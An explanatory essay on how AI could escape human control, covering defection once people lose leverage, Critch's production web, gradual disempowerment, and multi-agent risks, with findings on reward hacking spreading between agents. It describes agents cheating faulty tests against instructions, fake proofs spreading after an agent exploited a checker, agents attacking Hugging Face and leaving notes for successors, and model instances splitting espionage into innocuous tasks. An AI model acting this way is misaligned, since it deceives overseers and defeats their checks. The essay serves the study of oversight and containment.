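Suppose an AI system would gain 3 by breaking its agreements with people, and people could impose a loss of 10 on it by cutting off its supplies. The system would lose more than it gained by breaking them. If it becomes ten times as productive, it might gain 30 by breaking them, and a loss of 10 would no longer deter it. People could increase the penalty too, but they would find this hard if machines had begun to make the chips and run the power stations.

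The same paper considers whether laws could protect people instead, for example by giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts so that they benefit from trade. It argues that these rights support cooperation only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than defecting. For a law to bind the AI after that point, someone would have to enforce it, and people would have to trust the enforcer.

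This matters only for an AI system that would defect if doing so served its goals, which is the disputed premise of the instrumental convergence argument. But it does make dependence on people less reassuring, because the agents that need people least would be the hardest to govern. The trip agent is not one of these, since it depends on people for everything and will for years.

### Losing control without a rebellious agent

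The comparison with markets can also support the opposite conclusion, that people may lose control even if every machine follows its instructions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains that in such cases we learn more from the roles people occupy, such as producer and consumer,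 than from the choices of any particular firm.

Critch then imagines a "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they negotiate faster, and they eventually replace nearly all their staff. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so courts and regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are using up water, farmland and air that humans need, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

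Critch tells the story three ways. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they automate engineering first. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. All three end the same way because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. Critch therefore thinks that shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough, since another would take over its role. He would reduce the competitive pressure and build ways for companies to cooperate.

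One objection is that shareholders don't want to run out of air, so software that serves them faithfully should warn them and help them negotiate a solution with other companies. But the owners may have told the software to stop consulting them because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board might want every board to slow down, yet be unwilling to be the first to do so.

How serious this is depends on how much a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose supervised and unsupervised companies start with equal shares of an industry, and the supervised ones grow by 7% a year while the unsupervised ones grow by 10%. After 25 years, the supervised companies still have about a third of the industry, which leaves plenty of time to pass a law that applies to both. If the unsupervised companies instead double in size every year, the supervised ones have about 4% after five years.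 For Critch's story to happen, the gap would have to be closer to the one in the second case, or governments would have to fail to act for a generation, as they have on climate change.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a broader version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. AI could replace human workers and then human decision-makers. Machines could also produce most of what people read and watch, perhaps in forms that exploit human weaknesses. A government that no longer relied on its citizens' work would have less reason to represent them. Each change could make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues say that making every AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough to prevent these changes.

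In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages can still own property. If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners would still decide what culture to pay for, and the heads of the leading governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. Davidson concludes that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either involve AI systems with the wrong goals or end with power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that total disempowerment without misaligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those catastrophes.

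This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it is little reassurance to people who own no capital, because they would have lost control of the system even if a few dozen others had kept it. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate power in this way without anyone planning to seize it.

Davidson also thinks people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they would know much more than they do now. They would have time to notice the problem, but by then they might depend on the system too much to stop it. He also describes a version of the threat that he finds more convincing than he expected, in which people choose AI products that flatter them and play down the danger, and those who prefer truthful ones become a shrinking minority.

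In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. Jedlička borrows a historian's metaphor, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming.

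He is right that the humans in Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios are strangely passive. But resistance needs leverage. A strike works because an employer needs its workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need them. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while companies and governments still need people.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that corrigibility would solve the problem. It would certainly help, since people who changed their minds could still stop the machines. But a corrigible agent stops when someone responsible for it asks, and in Critch's story each owner has a reason not to ask, so every off switch in the production web could work and still go unused.

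### Many agents working together

Agents that trade or work together can bring about this situation on a small scale. Suppose 5,000 travellers' agents are watching fares to Lisbon, and the airlines use their own agents to set prices. When some seats sell, the airlines' agents raise the fare. The travellers' agents predict further increases and buy early, so the fare rises again. No agent has malfunctioned, and a traveller who stops one agent makes almost no difference, because another agent buys the seat. The airlines could end the loop by holding the fare steady for an hour.

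*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and Russell, has a category for harm from AI that many people built and for which no one is uniquely accountable. It is hard to know whom to contact about the Lisbon fares, or who would be legally responsible for them.

A group of agents may also have abilities or aims that its members lack. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say that a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it has no such representation and never adapts. They argue that a group of fairly simple agents can have more functional agency than any of its members. By this standard, a wheat market is more like a thermostat, because nothing in it represents outcomes in order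 to reach a goal of the market as a whole. A hundred agents that share a task and a message board are more like a firm, which has goals of its own.

Testing each agent separately can miss a danger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025. One instance of the model split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and other instances carried them out. An inspector who examined only one of those tasks might have found no reason to stop it.

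Agents can also spread bad conduct by copying each other. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described 100 agents trying to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. tbreak reports that one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and that fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints. They could not remove the fakes, so their objections did not stop the spread.

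### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

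Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of these agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. Lone agents who saw that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who did not see it cheated in 4 of 68.

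Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also copied cheats, though some did so less often. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's other models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

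Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have taken both permission to break the rule and a working method from a teammate's cheat, so they could still copy the method after a rejection withdrew the permission.

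Honest warnings worked well if they came early enough:

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| One unlabelled cheat, no warning | 61 of 80 |
| One unlabelled cheat, one warning | 12 of 80 |
| One unlabelled cheat, two warnings | 2 of 80 |
| In a separate experiment: an unlabelled cheat and a warning | 20% |
| In the same separate experiment: an accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |

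The warning's effect also depended on where it appeared. A message in the team's chat reduced cheating, but a note above an honest agent's code in the shared file made almost no difference.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no work carried a label. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

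Copying probably does not explain all of that difference, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The spread was not inevitable either. When networks worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating did no damage, so the results don't show that agents would copy a teammate who did something seriously harmful. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that they might, since one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

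### Stopping what agents share

These results suggest that stopping the agent that first misbehaves may achieve little, because other agents can still read its work. Operators would also have to remove that work, or at least keep it from spreading. Suppose that each visible cheat leads 1.8 other agents to cheat, on average. If a monitor hides half of all cheats before other agents can read them, each cheat leads to only 0.9 more, and the spread dies out. Hiding just over 44% would be enough. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread, and suggests that researchers should.

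Restarting agents may help too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. Restarting an agent therefore seems to remove most of what it has picked up, unless the new agent can read the same shared file. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deliberately left such notes for their successors.

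Using several models might slow the spread, since a model like Claude Opus 5.5 could supply the early warnings. This is a guess, because Vaid's large networks each used a single model. But using several models would also make the network harder to stop, because every company whose model it used would have to refuse its requests, unless somebody closed the file, message board or marketplace that the agents share.

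Anthropic expects some institutions to mix humans and AI and others to consist only of agents, where agents are faster or cheaper. It notes that people designed today's institutions on the assumption that human-speed oversight would be enough. In an agent-only institution, the shared files and marketplaces may be the last parts a person can close, provided someone has kept the authority to do so.
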